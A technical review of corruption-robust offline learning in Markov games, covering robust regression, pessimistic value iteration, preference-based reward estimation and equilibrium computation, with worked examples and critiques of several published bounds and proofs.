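In their single-agent work on corrupted datasets, Zhang and colleagues treat robust regression as a ready-made routine and specify what it must deliver. The routine receives $N$ records, of which a share ε may be false in every respect. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of genuine outcomes around their predictions, and $\kappa$ the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^{\top}]$. If $\kappa > 0$, the estimate $\hat w$ must satisfy

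$$\|\hat w - w^\star\| \lesssim \frac{\sigma\,\mathrm{poly}(d)}{\kappa\sqrt N} + \frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{\kappa}.$$

The mean squared prediction error must be at most of order $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{poly}(d)/N + \sigma^2\varepsilon$, whatever the value of $\kappa$. Even with unlimited data, this bound still allows a typical error of about $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or $0.1\sigma$ at ε = 1%.

*Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2020) describes one way to build such a routine. It first filters the records by their features, then applies Huber regression to those that remain. Huber regression penalizes small errors by their square but large ones only in proportion to their size, which reduces the influence of extreme outcomes.

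Methods that tolerate corrupted features assume that the clean features are fairly evenly spread. Chen and colleagues show why this assumption is needed. Suppose a share ε of the clean records have $\phi = 1$ and the rest have $\phi = 0$, the true slope is $R$, and there is no noise. The adversary changes an equal number of the $\phi = 0$ records to have $\phi = 1$ and outcome $-R$. Nobody can then tell whether the slope is $R$ or $-R$, so any method has a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon R^2$ in one of the two cases.

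Taken literally, the specification of Zhang and colleagues cannot be met here, because with $\sigma = 0$ it requires the error to vanish as the data grow. Their final bounds avoid this problem by replacing $\sigma$ with the noise scale of the rewards plus $H$, which also covers the range of the values.

### SCRAM

Chen and colleagues' own method, SCRAM (spectrally regularised alternating minimisation), needs no assumption about how the features are spread, but the features must be genuine. It gives each record a weight $a_\tau$ between 0 and 1 and alternates between two operations:

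- With the fit held fixed, it chooses the weights that make the weighted sum of squared errors smallest.
- With the weights held fixed, it refits by weighted least squares, subject to a limit on the length of $w$.

It stops when the weighted sum hardly falls any further.

Without limits on the weights, SCRAM could settle on a wrong fit and discard every record that contradicts it. It may therefore discard only about a share ε of the total weight. The discarded records must also satisfy

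$$\sum_{\tau}(1-a_\tau)\,\phi_\tau\phi_\tau^{\top} \preceq \varepsilon\sum_{\tau}\phi_\tau\phi_\tau^{\top},$$

up to a small allowance. In a finite game, this means that SCRAM may discard at most a share ε of each cell. If chance decides which records are false, the truly false ones meet this condition with high probability.

Chen and colleagues prove that the typical prediction error over the recorded features is then at most of order

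$$\varepsilon\sigma\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)},$$

plus terms that vanish as the data grow. No method can do better than order $\varepsilon\sigma$. SCRAM works for ε below one third. If a third of the records followed a different line, it could get stuck on that line by keeping those records and a random half of the others, since this discards only a third of the total. A more expensive version that uses sum-of-squares programming works for ε up to one half.

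Older methods minimise a convex loss, such as the absolute error or the Huber loss. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any such loss, minimising it can give a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^3 R\sigma$, where $R$ bounds the true predictions. This is worse than SCRAM's error once $R$ exceeds about $\sigma/\varepsilon$. In their example, nearly all records have small features, and the adversary corrupts some of these to tilt the fitted line. The error is then large on the few records with large features, because an outlier-resistant loss gives them too little weight.

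SCRAM often improves less on plain least squares in Markov games with bounded values. If outcomes lie in a range of length $B$ and the false records occur at random, least squares already has a typical error of about $\varepsilon B$ given enough data, because the false records account for only about a share $\varepsilon$ of the squared features in any direction. SCRAM reduces the error to about $\varepsilon\sigma$, which helps when the next state is nearly certain but some states are much worse than others. Chen and colleagues refer to such tasks when they mention catastrophic states that a learner must avoid.

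SCRAM's guarantee does not cover an adversary that chooses which outcomes to falsify. In the example with the slope $R$, that adversary can leave every feature unchanged and reverse the outcomes of exactly the records with $\phi = 1$, which again gives a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon R^2$.

### Robust Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration

Nika and colleagues put these regression routines into *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* to learn two-player zero-sum games from corrupted data. The algorithm works as follows:

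1. Split the data into $H$ batches, one for each step, and set $\underline V_{H+1} = \overline V_{H+1} = 0$.
2. At step $h$, fit one weight vector $\underline w_h$ to the outcomes $r + \underline V_{h+1}(s')$ and another, $\overline w_h$, to the outcomes $r + \overline V_{h+1}(s')$.
3. Form a lower and an upper estimate of the Q function, both clipped to lie between 0 and $H-h+1$:

$$\underline Q_h = \phi^{\top}\underline w_h - \Gamma_h, \qquad \overline Q_h = \phi^{\top}\overline w_h + \Gamma_h.$$

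4. In each state, solve the matrix game with payoffs $\underline Q_h$ and keep the row player's mix $\hat\pi_h$. Then solve the game with payoffs $\overline Q_h$ and keep the column player's mix $\hat\nu_h$.
5. Let $\underline V_h$ and $\overline V_h$ be the values of the two games, and go back one step.

The bonus $\Gamma_h$ is meant to be at least as large as the fitting error. Caution means underestimating payoffs for the row player, which maximises them, and overestimating them for the column player, which minimises them. The algorithm discards the column player's mixed strategy $\nu'_h$ from the lower game and the row player's mixed strategy $\pi'_h$ from the upper game.

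Separate batches are meant to keep $\underline V_{h+1}$ independent of the records the learner uses at step $h$. Zhang and colleagues note that the usual alternative, an argument that covers all possible value functions at once, adds a factor of $\sqrt d$ to the sampling error. However, an adversary that has read the whole dataset can choose its false records for step $h+1$ based on the genuine ones for step $h$, which destroys the independence. Against such an adversary, it is safer to use the alternative argument and accept the extra factor.

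The split also affects the meaning of ε. Both papers assign records to batches at random, which spreads the false ones evenly. This works only if the same transition law applies at every step. If the laws differ, each batch must come from a single step. An adversary that concentrates on one step can then falsify a share $\varepsilon H$ of that step's batch, so the bonuses must allow for $\varepsilon H$ at every step, and bounds proportional to ε grow by a factor of $H$.

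### How the bonuses bound the gap

Suppose that every bonus does cover the error of its fit. Then the lower estimate is never too high, and it is too low by at most twice the bonus:

$$0 \le r_h + P_h\underline V_{h+1} - \underline Q_h \le 2\Gamma_h.$$

Let $V^{\hat\pi,\ast}$ be what the row player gets from $\hat\pi$ when the column player responds as harmfully as possible. Working backwards from the last step shows that $\underline V_h \le V_h^{\hat\pi,\ast}$. If this holds at step $h+1$, then $\underline Q_h$ is no higher than the true payoff of continuing with $\hat\pi$ against the worst response. The mix $\hat\pi_h$ secures $\underline V_h$ when the payoffs are $\underline Q_h$, so it secures at least as much when they are higher. By the same argument, $\overline V_h$ is at least $V_h^{\ast,\hat\nu}$, the most that any row player can get against $\hat\nu$. The equilibrium gap, here the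 sum of the two players' possible gains, therefore satisfies

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi,\hat\nu) = V_1^{\ast,\hat\nu} - V_1^{\hat\pi,\ast} \le \overline V_1 - \underline V_1.$$

The learner can compute the right-hand side from its data, so it obtains a certificate as well as a pair of policies.

To see how large the certificate can be, compare $\underline V$ with the true value of the game, $V^\star$. The equilibrium policy $\pi^\star$ earns at least $V^\star_h$ against any column policy, including the discarded $\nu'$. In the lower game, $\hat\pi_h$ is a best reply to $\nu'_h$, so switching to $\pi^\star_h$ cannot raise the payoff above $\underline V_h$. Together these give

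$$V^\star_h - \underline V_h \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star,\nu'}\big[\,2\Gamma_h + V^\star_{h+1} - \underline V_{h+1}\,\big].$$

Applying this at every step adds up the bonuses along the path of $(\pi^\star,\nu')$. The upper game gives the matching sum for $(\pi',\nu^\star)$, so that

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi,\hat\nu) \le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star,\nu'}[\Gamma_h] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi',\nu^\star}[\Gamma_h]\Big).$$

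On each of these paths, at least one player follows the equilibrium. The policies $\nu'$ and $\pi'$ depend on the data and cannot be known in advance, so the coverage condition has to include every one-sided deviation.

With the bonus set to zero, the lower and upper fits coincide and the learner solves a single matrix game in each state. If $e_h$ is the largest error of any fitted value at step $h$, the same induction gives a gap of at most $2\sum_h e_h$. The least-sampled cell in the game can then determine the bound, even if no sensible player would visit it.

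### An example with uneven data

In the two-player example, suppose (top, left) makes up 40% of the dataset, (top, right) 30%, (bottom, left) 25% and (bottom, right) 5%. With ε = 1% and no sampling error, dividing ε by each share gives bonuses of 0.025, 0.033, 0.04 and 0.2.

The adversary uses its whole budget on (bottom, right), where it can falsify a fifth of the records. The true chance of the good state there is 0.6. The adversary can raise the observed frequency to 0.8 or lower it to 0.4.

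| Recorded chance after (bottom, right) | Bonuses | Chance of top | Learner's value estimate | True guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | None | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | ε / share | 0.42 | 0.460 | 0.474 |
| 0.4 | None | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 | ε / share | 1.00 | 0.267 | 0.30 |

If the data give 0.8 for (bottom, right), pessimism helps the row player. Without pessimism, the row player overvalues bottom and secures only 0.45, although it expects 0.55. Pessimism lowers the estimate for (bottom, right) to its true value of 0.6, and the row player then secures 0.474, close to the game's value of 0.48.

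If the data show 0.4, pessimism makes the outcome worse because it lowers an estimate that is already too low. The row player's pessimistic payoff estimates are then 0.875 and 0.267 for top, and 0.16 and 0.2 for bottom, so it always plays top and secures only 0.30, compared with 0.375 without bonuses.

The learner cannot know this from the data. A recorded 0.4 could also come from a true 0.2 if the adversary turned bad outcomes into good ones. In that game, the policy without bonuses secures only 0.225, while always playing top still secures 0.30. Pessimism therefore gives a valid lower bound but does not always give a better policy. A pessimistic learner chooses the mix with the highest value that the lower payoffs can guarantee.

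The gap, counting both players, behaves similarly. When the data show 0.8, it is 0.10 without pessimism and 0.12 with it. When they show 0.4, it is 0.175 without pessimism and 0.19 with it. The bonuses make the learner do slightly worse in both cases, but they let it certify the result, with certificates of 0.165 and 0.23. The sum of bonuses is looser still, at 0.37 in the first case. The slack arises partly because each cell's bonus is calculated as if the adversary had used its entire budget there, which can be true of only one cell.

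Pessimism helps more when a rarely recorded action is bad. Suppose the row player has a third action that leads to the good state with probability 0.1 against either column. It appears in 1% of the records, half with each column, and the other cells keep their proportions. The adversary marks all these records as successes and leaves the rest unchanged. Without bonuses, the row player always chooses the third action and gets 0.1. With bonuses, the lower estimate for that action is 0, so the row player mixes top and bottom and secures about 0.40. The bonuses don't protect the column player in this way. Its upper estimate rises to 1 because it cannot rule out that the third action always leads to the good state.

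The bonuses protect the players only if the learner does not underestimate ε. Assuming 0.5% instead of 1% halves all four bonuses. With 0.8 recorded after (bottom, right), the row player then calculates a guaranteed value of 0.507 but secures only 0.461.

### Four upper bounds

Nika and colleagues state four upper bounds on the gap for linear games. The bounds differ in which dataset satisfies the coverage condition and in what the adversary may change. The table shows the part of each bound that remains with unlimited data, ignoring constants and logarithms and assuming the reward noise is at most $H$. Here $\mathcal{E}$ is SCRAM's prediction error, $\kappa$ and $c_1$ are the constants of uniform coverage and low relative uncertainty, and $\lVert\phi\rVert_{\Lambda^{-1}}$ is $\sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$.

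| Coverage | What may be false | Bonus | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, in the corrupted data | Whole records | 0 | $H^2\varepsilon/\kappa$ |
| Low relative uncertainty, in the corrupted data | Rewards and next states | $(\sqrt K\,\mathcal{E} + 2H\sqrt d)\,\lVert\phi\rVert_{\Lambda^{-1}}$ | $H^2\varepsilon\sqrt{d/c_1}$ |
| Low relative uncertainty, in the clean data only | Whole records | $\big(\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)K}\,\mathcal{E} + (\sqrt{\varepsilon K}+2)H\sqrt d\big)\lVert\phi\rVert_{\Lambda^{-1}}$ | $H^2 d\sqrt{\varepsilon/c_1}$ |
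| The same, with every feature vector at least $c_2$ long | Whole records | $\big(2(1-\varepsilon)K\mathcal{E} + \varepsilon KH\sqrt d + H\sqrt{Kd}\big)\lVert\Lambda^{-1}\phi\rVert$ | $H^2 d^{3/2}\varepsilon/(c_1c_2)$ |

The constants in these bounds can also depend on the dimension. With $\kappa = c_1 = 1/d$ and $c_2 = 1/\sqrt d$, the four gaps are $H^2d\varepsilon$, $H^2d\varepsilon$, $H^2d^{3/2}\sqrt\varepsilon$ and $H^2d^3\varepsilon$. The first two exceed the lower bound $Hd\varepsilon$ by only a factor of $H$. The last two equal $H^2\sqrt{d^3\varepsilon}$ and $H^2d^3\varepsilon$, so the extra condition on feature length improves the bound exactly when $d^3\varepsilon < 1$.

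Under uniform coverage, robust least squares makes every fitted value accurate to within about $H\varepsilon/\kappa$, and errors of this size over $H$ steps give the first bound. The bound for clean covariates uses SCRAM, whose typical error $\mathcal{E}$ is an average over the recorded features. The error at a particular $\phi$ can therefore be larger where the data are sparse, and the factor $\lVert\phi\rVert_{\Lambda^{-1}}$ accounts for this. Low relative uncertainty keeps the average of this factor below $\sqrt{d/(c_1K)}$ along the paths that matter.

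This second bound requires a weaker adversary than Nika and colleagues' general assumption allows. Under that assumption, the adversary chooses which records to replace, but the proof assumes that a coin flip decides whether each outcome is false, as SCRAM requires. The difference is large in rare cells. In a finite game with plenty of data, the SCRAM bonus for a cell with share $w$ is about $\varepsilon\sigma/\sqrt w$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is at most about 0.045 for (bottom, right) in the uneven dataset, while an adversary that chooses its records can move the cell by 0.2.

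The sampling error may also fall more slowly than the $1/\sqrt K$ rate the paper states in all four theorems. When ε is positive, Chen and colleagues' guarantee for SCRAM includes terms that shrink only as $K^{-1/4}$ and $K^{-1/8}$, which Nika and colleagues' version leaves out. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the $K^{-1/4}$ term is unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors.

Nika and colleagues write that the algorithm for uniform coverage does not require ε, because its bonus is zero. They later write that robust least squares and SCRAM both require ε. The algorithm can therefore run without ε only if it uses a regression routine that does not need ε, such as plain averages in a finite game. SCRAM needs only an upper bound on ε.

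### Where the square root comes from

The $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in the third bound comes from false features. SCRAM's guarantee limits the squared prediction error on genuine features to about $\mathcal{E}^2$ per record. On the $\varepsilon K$ false features, the proof can use only the general limit on the length of the weight vectors, which allows a squared error of about $H^2d$ per record. The total is of order

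$$\lVert \hat w - w^\star\rVert_{\Lambda}^2 \lesssim K\mathcal{E}^2 + \varepsilon K H^2 d + H^2 d.$$

A share ε of the records thus adds a term proportional to ε to the squared error, and so a term proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ to the error itself. Multiplying $H\sqrt{\varepsilon Kd}$ by the path average $\sqrt{d/(c_1K)}$ gives $Hd\sqrt{\varepsilon/c_1}$ per step.

To recover a rate proportional to ε, Nika and colleagues split the prediction error differently:

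$$\big|\phi^{\top}(\hat w - w^\star)\big| \le \lVert\Lambda^{-1}\phi\rVert \cdot \lVert\Lambda(\hat w - w^\star)\rVert.$$

The second factor contains $\Lambda$ instead of its square root, so the false records contribute at most about $\varepsilon K H\sqrt d$ to it. For the proof to work, the first factor must then be of order $1/K$. Low relative uncertainty implies that $\phi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi$ is of order $1/K$. The paper argues that if every feature vector has length at least $c_2$, then $\lVert\Lambda^{-1}\phi\rVert$ is at most $\phi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi/c_2$ on average.

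This last step is not valid in general, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the opposite direction, $\phi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi \le \lVert\phi\rVert\,\lVert\Lambda^{-1}\phi\rVert$. The two sides are equal only if $\phi$ is an eigenvector of $\Lambda$, as it is in a finite game. The step fails, for example, when 99.99% of the records have the feature vector (1, 0), the rest have (0, 1), and the players' path always has (0.99, 0.01). The constant $c_1$ is then about one half, and the paper's inequality would limit $\lVert\Lambda^{-1}\phi\rVert$ to about $4/K$. With enough data, its true size is about $100/K$.

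Two other steps leave gaps in the proofs of both bounds that assume coverage of the clean data only. First, the proofs apply SCRAM's error rate to data with false features, although Chen and colleagues show that false features can force an error of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. This does not affect the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ bound, since robust least squares could supply an estimate with an error of that order, but it would bring $\sqrt\varepsilon$ back into the other bound. Second, the proofs assume that an attack can only slightly weaken coverage. But if the adversary relabels every record of a rare cell, the learner has no data there, and $\lVert\phi\rVert_{\Lambda^{-1}}$ is 1 however large $K$ is. Both rates therefore still need a complete proof for general linear games with false features.

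In a finite game, plain averages avoid all of these difficulties. Let $w$ be a cell's share of the clean data and $w'$ its share of the data the learner receives, and set the bonus to $H\min\{1,\varepsilon/w'\}$, again ignoring sampling error. If $w$ is at least $2\varepsilon$, the attack can at most halve it, so the bonus is at most $2H\varepsilon/w$. If $w$ is smaller, $2H\varepsilon/w$ exceeds $H$ and the limit holds anyway. Low relative uncertainty means that a path which reaches the cell with probability $q$ has $q/w \le 1/c_1$. Averaging the bonus over the $d$ cells of a step therefore gives at most $2Hd\varepsilon/c_1$, and the sum over all steps is of order

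$$\frac{H^2 d\,\varepsilon}{c_1}.$$

This bound is proportional to ε and assumes coverage only for the clean data. It holds even if the adversary chooses which records to corrupt and rewrites them completely, as long as it corrupts at most a fraction ε of the records at each step.

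## More than two agents and preference data

The pessimistic method for two-player zero-sum games relies on the game having a single value. The learner computes lower and upper bounds on this value, and the difference between them bounds the equilibrium gap. Games with more agents, or with two agents whose interests partly agree, may have no single value. The table shows a one-step game of this kind, with agent 1's payoff listed first.

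| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| Bottom | 0.5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both (top, left) and (bottom, right) are Nash equilibria, but each agent gets 0.5 in one and 1 in the other. Unlike the two players of a zero-sum game, the agents also cannot compute their halves of an equilibrium separately. If agent 1 picks top from one equilibrium and agent 2 picks right from the other, agent 1 gets 0 and could get 1 by switching to bottom. Finding even one Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is PPAD-hard.

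### Minimising an estimated gap

Cui and Du (2022), in *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus*, do without a game value by estimating the gap itself. For each product policy $\pi$, their learner computes a pessimistic estimate of what each agent gets under $\pi$ and an optimistic estimate of what its best response would get. With $n$ agents, the estimated gap is

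$$\widetilde{\mathrm{Gap}}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\overline V^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}_{i,1}(s_1) - \underline V^{\pi}_{i,1}(s_1)\Big],$$

and the learner returns the policy that makes it smallest. The gap in this work adds up all agents' possible gains. Cui and Du assume clean data. In their 2026 paper, Nika and colleagues apply the same idea to corrupted data, using robust regression to estimate the values.

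Suppose each bonus $\Gamma_h$ covers the error of its fit. Then the same backward induction as for two players shows that $\underline V^{\pi}_{i,1}$ is never too high and $\overline V^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}_{i,1}$ is never too low, so their difference is at least the most agent $i$ could gain by deviating. The estimated gap is therefore never below the true one.

Now let $\hat\pi$ be the learned policy and $\pi^\star$ a Nash equilibrium. Since $\hat\pi$ minimises the estimated gap,

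$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi) \le \widetilde{\mathrm{Gap}}(\hat\pi) \le \widetilde{\mathrm{Gap}}(\pi^\star) \le 2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi'_i,\pi^\star_{-i}}[\Gamma_h] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[\Gamma_h]\Big),$$

where $\pi'_i$ is the deviation that looks best for agent $i$ under the optimistic estimates. The last inequality holds because the true gap of $\pi^\star$ is zero, so its estimated gap consists entirely of estimation error. At most one agent deviates on any of these paths, which makes unilateral coverage sufficient.

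Suppose that in the example ε = 1% and the records are split equally among three cells, with none in (bottom, right). The bonus is 0.03 in the recorded cells, and the estimates for the unseen cell range from 0 to 1. At (top, left), each agent's best response is worth at most 0.53 and its current payoff is at least 0.47, so the estimated gap, summed over the two agents, is 0.12. At (bottom, right), the estimated gap is 2. The learner therefore chooses (top, left), whose true gap is zero, although the other equilibrium, (bottom, right), would pay each agent twice as much.

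The method's main computational burden is its search over joint policies. With three agents, two actions per agent, ten states and ten steps, there are about $10^{90}$ deterministic joint policies, and the search must also consider randomised policies. Both of Nika and colleagues' algorithms for Nash equilibria use this search.

### Labels in place of rewards

The dataset in the 2026 paper contains no rewards. It consists of $K$ pairs of episodes, one played under a policy $\mu$ and the other under a reference policy $\mu_{\text{ref}}$. For each pair $(\tau,\tau')$, every agent has a label that records which episode it prefers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agent $i$ prefers $\tau$ with probability

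$$\sigma\big(R_i(\tau) - R_i(\tau')\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $R_i$ is the agent's total reward in the episode. If one episode is better by 1, the agent prefers it 73% of the time, and if it is better by 3, 95% of the time. The adversary reads the whole dataset and may replace any $\varepsilon K$ of the pairs, including their labels. The underlying game is a linear Markov game.

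All three algorithms first estimate each agent's rewards from the labels, then fit values by robust regression and look for a joint policy with a small estimated gap. To estimate transitions, the data must cover the features at each step, as before. Estimating rewards also requires the differences between the features of paired episodes to cover the relevant directions, because a label depends only on such a difference. The constants for uniform coverage are $\xi_P$ for transitions and $\xi_R$ for rewards, and the corresponding constants for unilateral coverage are $C_P$ and $C_R$.

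Taken literally, uniform coverage of rewards is impossible in a finite game with one feature per cell. Adding the same constant to every reward at some step doesn't change the preference labels, so the constant can't be recovered from them. The constant doesn't change any equilibrium gap either, so one could repair the condition by setting one cell's reward at each step to zero.

### Trimmed maximum likelihood under uniform coverage

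Without corruption, the learner could estimate rewards by logistic regression, choosing the parameters $\theta$ that make the observed labels most likely. Trimmed maximum likelihood also chooses which pairs to discard:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \max_{|\mathcal{S}| = (1-\varepsilon)K}\; \sum_{k \in \mathcal{S}} \ln P_\theta(\text{label}_k \mid \tau_k, \tau'_k).$$

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) uses this estimator for a single agent. Its algorithm alternates between keeping the $(1-\varepsilon)K$ pairs whose labels are most likely under the current $\theta$ and refitting $\theta$ to those pairs, until the likelihood barely increases. False episodes with extreme features could still dominate the fit, so before fitting, the algorithm rescales the features with a robust estimate of their covariance and filters out outliers.

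Nika and colleagues raise and lower each estimated reward by a bound on its error, then search for the policy with the smallest estimated gap. With unlimited data, their theorem leaves a gap of order

$$nH\varepsilon\left(\frac{e^{H+\sqrt{\ln(n/2\delta\varepsilon)}}}{\xi_R} + \frac{H\sqrt d}{\xi_P}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure and the reward noise is at most $H\sqrt d$. The paper's summary table leaves out the factor $e^H$ and gives a bound almost proportional to ε. For $H = 10$, this factor is about 22,000.

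The exponential arises because labels carry little information about large differences in reward. An agent prefers an episode that is better by 9 with probability 99.988%, and one that is better by 10 with probability 99.995%. An adversary that flips fewer than one label in 10,000 can make these two cases look the same. With two agents, ten steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and $\delta$ = 5%, the bound is vacuous unless ε is below about a millionth of $\xi_R$, ignoring constants.

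For a single agent under uniform coverage, Mandal and colleagues state a bound with $H^3$ instead of the exponential. They assume that label probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, but these probabilities may come within about $e^{-H}$ of 0 or 1 when total rewards can differ by up to $H$.

### Uncertain rewards under unilateral coverage

With only unilateral coverage, the labels may not determine every reward parameter, so the learner keeps a confidence set of all parameters that fit the labels nearly as well as the trimmed estimate does.

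A single agent can look for the policy with the best worst case over this set. Mandal and colleagues first do this using only the policies and value estimates from an existing robust learner, which gives an error of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. They then develop a primal-dual method that also supplies gradients and reduces the error to order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. At ε = 1% these rates are 0.32 and 0.10. Primal-dual methods rely on a single agent maximising one objective. A general game has several objectives, and Nika and colleagues write that no analogous theory exists for Markov games.

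Their alternative is projected gradient ascent on the reward parameters. They want parameters in the confidence set that make the gap at a covered equilibrium $\pi^\star$ as large as possible. For fixed policies the gap is linear in the rewards, and its gradient is the difference in average features between a deviation and the equilibrium. The learner does not know $\pi^\star$, so it uses the difference in average features between $\mu$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ instead, which it estimates with a robust mean. After $T_1$ steps it averages the parameters and searches for the joint policy with the smallest estimated gap. With unlimited data, the stated bound is of order

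$$n H^{5/2} d^{3/4}\sqrt\varepsilon\,\big(C_R^{-1/2} + C_P^{-1/2} + T_1^{-1/2}\big).$$

The gradient steps contribute little to this guarantee. The substitute gradient does not depend on the current parameters, so the ascent moves them in one fixed direction until they reach the edge of the confidence set. A lemma in the paper bounds the gap of $\pi^\star$ for every parameter in the set, so that part of the proof would work equally well with any of them, including the trimmed estimate itself.

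The proof also doesn't justify its step from the estimated rewards to the true ones. It applies the lemma to the learned policy under the true rewards, but the lemma covers only a policy that minimises the estimated gap under those same rewards. The learner minimised that gap under the estimated rewards, and the resulting policy may depend on rewards that the labels do not determine.

Choosing the policy differently would fix this problem. The learner could compute each joint policy's largest estimated gap over the confidence set and return the policy that minimizes it. The true parameters lie in the set with high probability, so the true gap is at most this largest estimated gap, which is small at $\pi^\star$ by the same calculation as in the lemma. But the value fits would have to be accurate for all parameters and policies at once, and the search, already infeasible, would become larger.

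The stated bound also omits a constant that the proof uses to convert errors in label probabilities into errors in rewards. For the range of rewards the paper allows, this constant is about $e^{2H\sqrt d}$, so the bound is still exponential in $H$ under unilateral coverage. The terms for transition errors add up to $nH^2d\sqrt{\varepsilon/C_P}$, which exceeds the stated order when $d > H^2$. Apart from the factor $n$, this sum has the same order as the two-player bound that assumes coverage of the clean data only.

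### Optimistic Hedge for a coarse correlated equilibrium

Nika and colleagues' third algorithm avoids the search by aiming for a CCE. It keeps the reward estimates from gradient ascent and works backwards from the last step. In each state it treats the current value estimates as a one-step game and runs Optimistic Hedge for $T_2$ rounds. Optimistic Hedge is a form of exponential weights that counts the latest losses twice, the second time as a forecast of the next ones:

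$$x^{t+1}(a) \propto x^t(a)\, e^{-\beta\left(2\ell^t(a) - \ell^{t-1}(a)\right)}.$$

Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich (2021) prove in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* that if all agents use this rule, each agent's total regret after $T$ rounds grows only as a power of $\log T$. Average play then approaches a CCE at a rate of about $1/T$, compared with $1/\sqrt T$ for standard low-regret methods. Nika and colleagues accordingly add a term of order $Hn^2/T_2$, ignoring logarithms, to their previous bound. However, their pseudocode shows exponential weights without the forecast. It also computes the losses once, before the rounds begin, but the agents must update them as the others' policies change.

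The faster rate may matter only for very long runs. In *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026) prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt n \log A \log T$, with explicit constants, for $n$ agents with $A$ actions each over $T$ rounds. For ten agents with ten actions each, this bound drops below the standard one for exponential weights only after about 600 billion rounds. The step size must also shrink as $T$ grows. Dagan and colleagues construct three-player games with many actions in which one player's regret grows in proportion to $T$ at any fixed step size that is not extremely small.

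Nika and colleagues describe the algorithm's running time as quasi-polynomial. It includes the term $(nd)^{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, which is about $10^{14}$ for ten agents, $d = 100$ and ε = 1% with natural logarithms. This is large, but far smaller than the number of joint policies in even a modest game. The drawback of the faster algorithm is that it guarantees only a CCE, which is weaker, and the agents need a shared random signal when they play.

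The algorithm may also need more coverage than the theorem assumes, because each agent's policy responds only to its pessimistic payoffs. In the example with (bottom, right) missing from the data, agent 1's pessimistic payoffs are 0.47 against left and 0 against right, whether it plays top or bottom. Agent 2 is likewise indifferent between left and right. If both start with even mixes, neither ever changes its policy. In the true game, each gets 0.5 and could get 0.75 by switching. The gap is therefore 0.5, even though the data cover (top, left) and every deviation from it.

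The proof compares the algorithm's estimated gap with the smallest estimated gap of any joint policy. Low regret does not justify this comparison, because it ensures only that each agent does well against the others' actual play, which may lead to parts of the game that the data do not cover. This problem does not arise under uniform coverage, because the value estimates are accurate everywhere.

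In a one-step game, the learner could instead minimise the estimated gap over all correlated policies by solving a linear program. This would find (top, left) in the example. In longer games, the estimates at early steps depend on the policies at later ones, so solving one linear program per state need not give the smallest overall gap. Cui and Du listed computing correlated and coarse correlated equilibria efficiently from recorded data as an open problem. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) proposes a method for data that no adversary has contaminated. Each agent starts from a reference policy and makes mirror-descent updates with a relative-entropy penalty.

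### Corrupted transitions with observed rewards

If the dataset records rewards, the learner does not need trimmed maximum likelihood or a confidence set for rewards. The constants $\xi_R$ and $C_R$ and the exponential factors also disappear from the bounds. Computation and transition coverage remain problems.

Under uniform coverage, there is a simple method for any number of agents. At each step, fit one Q function per agent by robust regression and compute an approximate CCE of the resulting game in each state. If no fitted value is wrong by more than $e_h$ at step $h$, and no agent can gain more than $\delta_h$ in any of that step's fitted games, backward induction bounds each agent's possible gain by

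$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}(2e_h + \delta_h).$$

With the errors of robust least squares, this is of order $H^2\varepsilon/\kappa$ plus the $\delta_h$ terms, where $\kappa$ is the uniform-coverage constant. The bound applies to each agent separately, so it has no factor $n$. The method doesn't need to search over whole policies, but evaluating one action of one agent can still take a lot of computation. With ten agents and ten actions each, it requires averaging over a billion combinations of the others' actions, unless the payoffs have a structure that simplifies the average or the learner samples the combinations.

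Unilateral coverage still requires a search over policies, but in a finite game the resulting bound need not contain $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Cui and Du's treatment of sampling error suggests how to keep the bound small. They compute one bonus for a whole joint policy in a state, instead of averaging separate bonuses for its joint actions. Sampling errors for different joint actions then partly cancel, and the data required grows with $\sum_i A_i$ instead of $\prod_i A_i$.

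False records do not cancel in this way, but the adversary has to divide its budget between cells. Let $w(s,\mathbf a)$ be a cell's share of the received data at a given step. False records can then shift the policy's average payoff in state $s$ by at most

$$H\varepsilon\,\max_{\mathbf a}\frac{\pi(\mathbf a \mid s)}{w(s,\mathbf a)}.$$

Separate bonuses would give a sum over joint actions instead of the maximum. In a one-step game, if three agents each choose evenly between two actions and each of the eight joint actions makes up an eighth of the data, separate bonuses average $8\varepsilon$, while the combined bonus is $\varepsilon$.

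Using the combined bonus in the estimated gap gives a bound of order

$$\frac{nH^2S\,\varepsilon}{c_1},$$

where $c_1$ is again the constant of low relative uncertainty. This assumes that every relevant share is well above ε and ignores sampling error. The number of joint actions no longer appears explicitly, but $c_1$ is small if some relevant joint actions are rare. Nika and colleagues leave open whether $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is necessary under non-uniform coverage. For finite games with observed rewards, this derivation shows that it is not.

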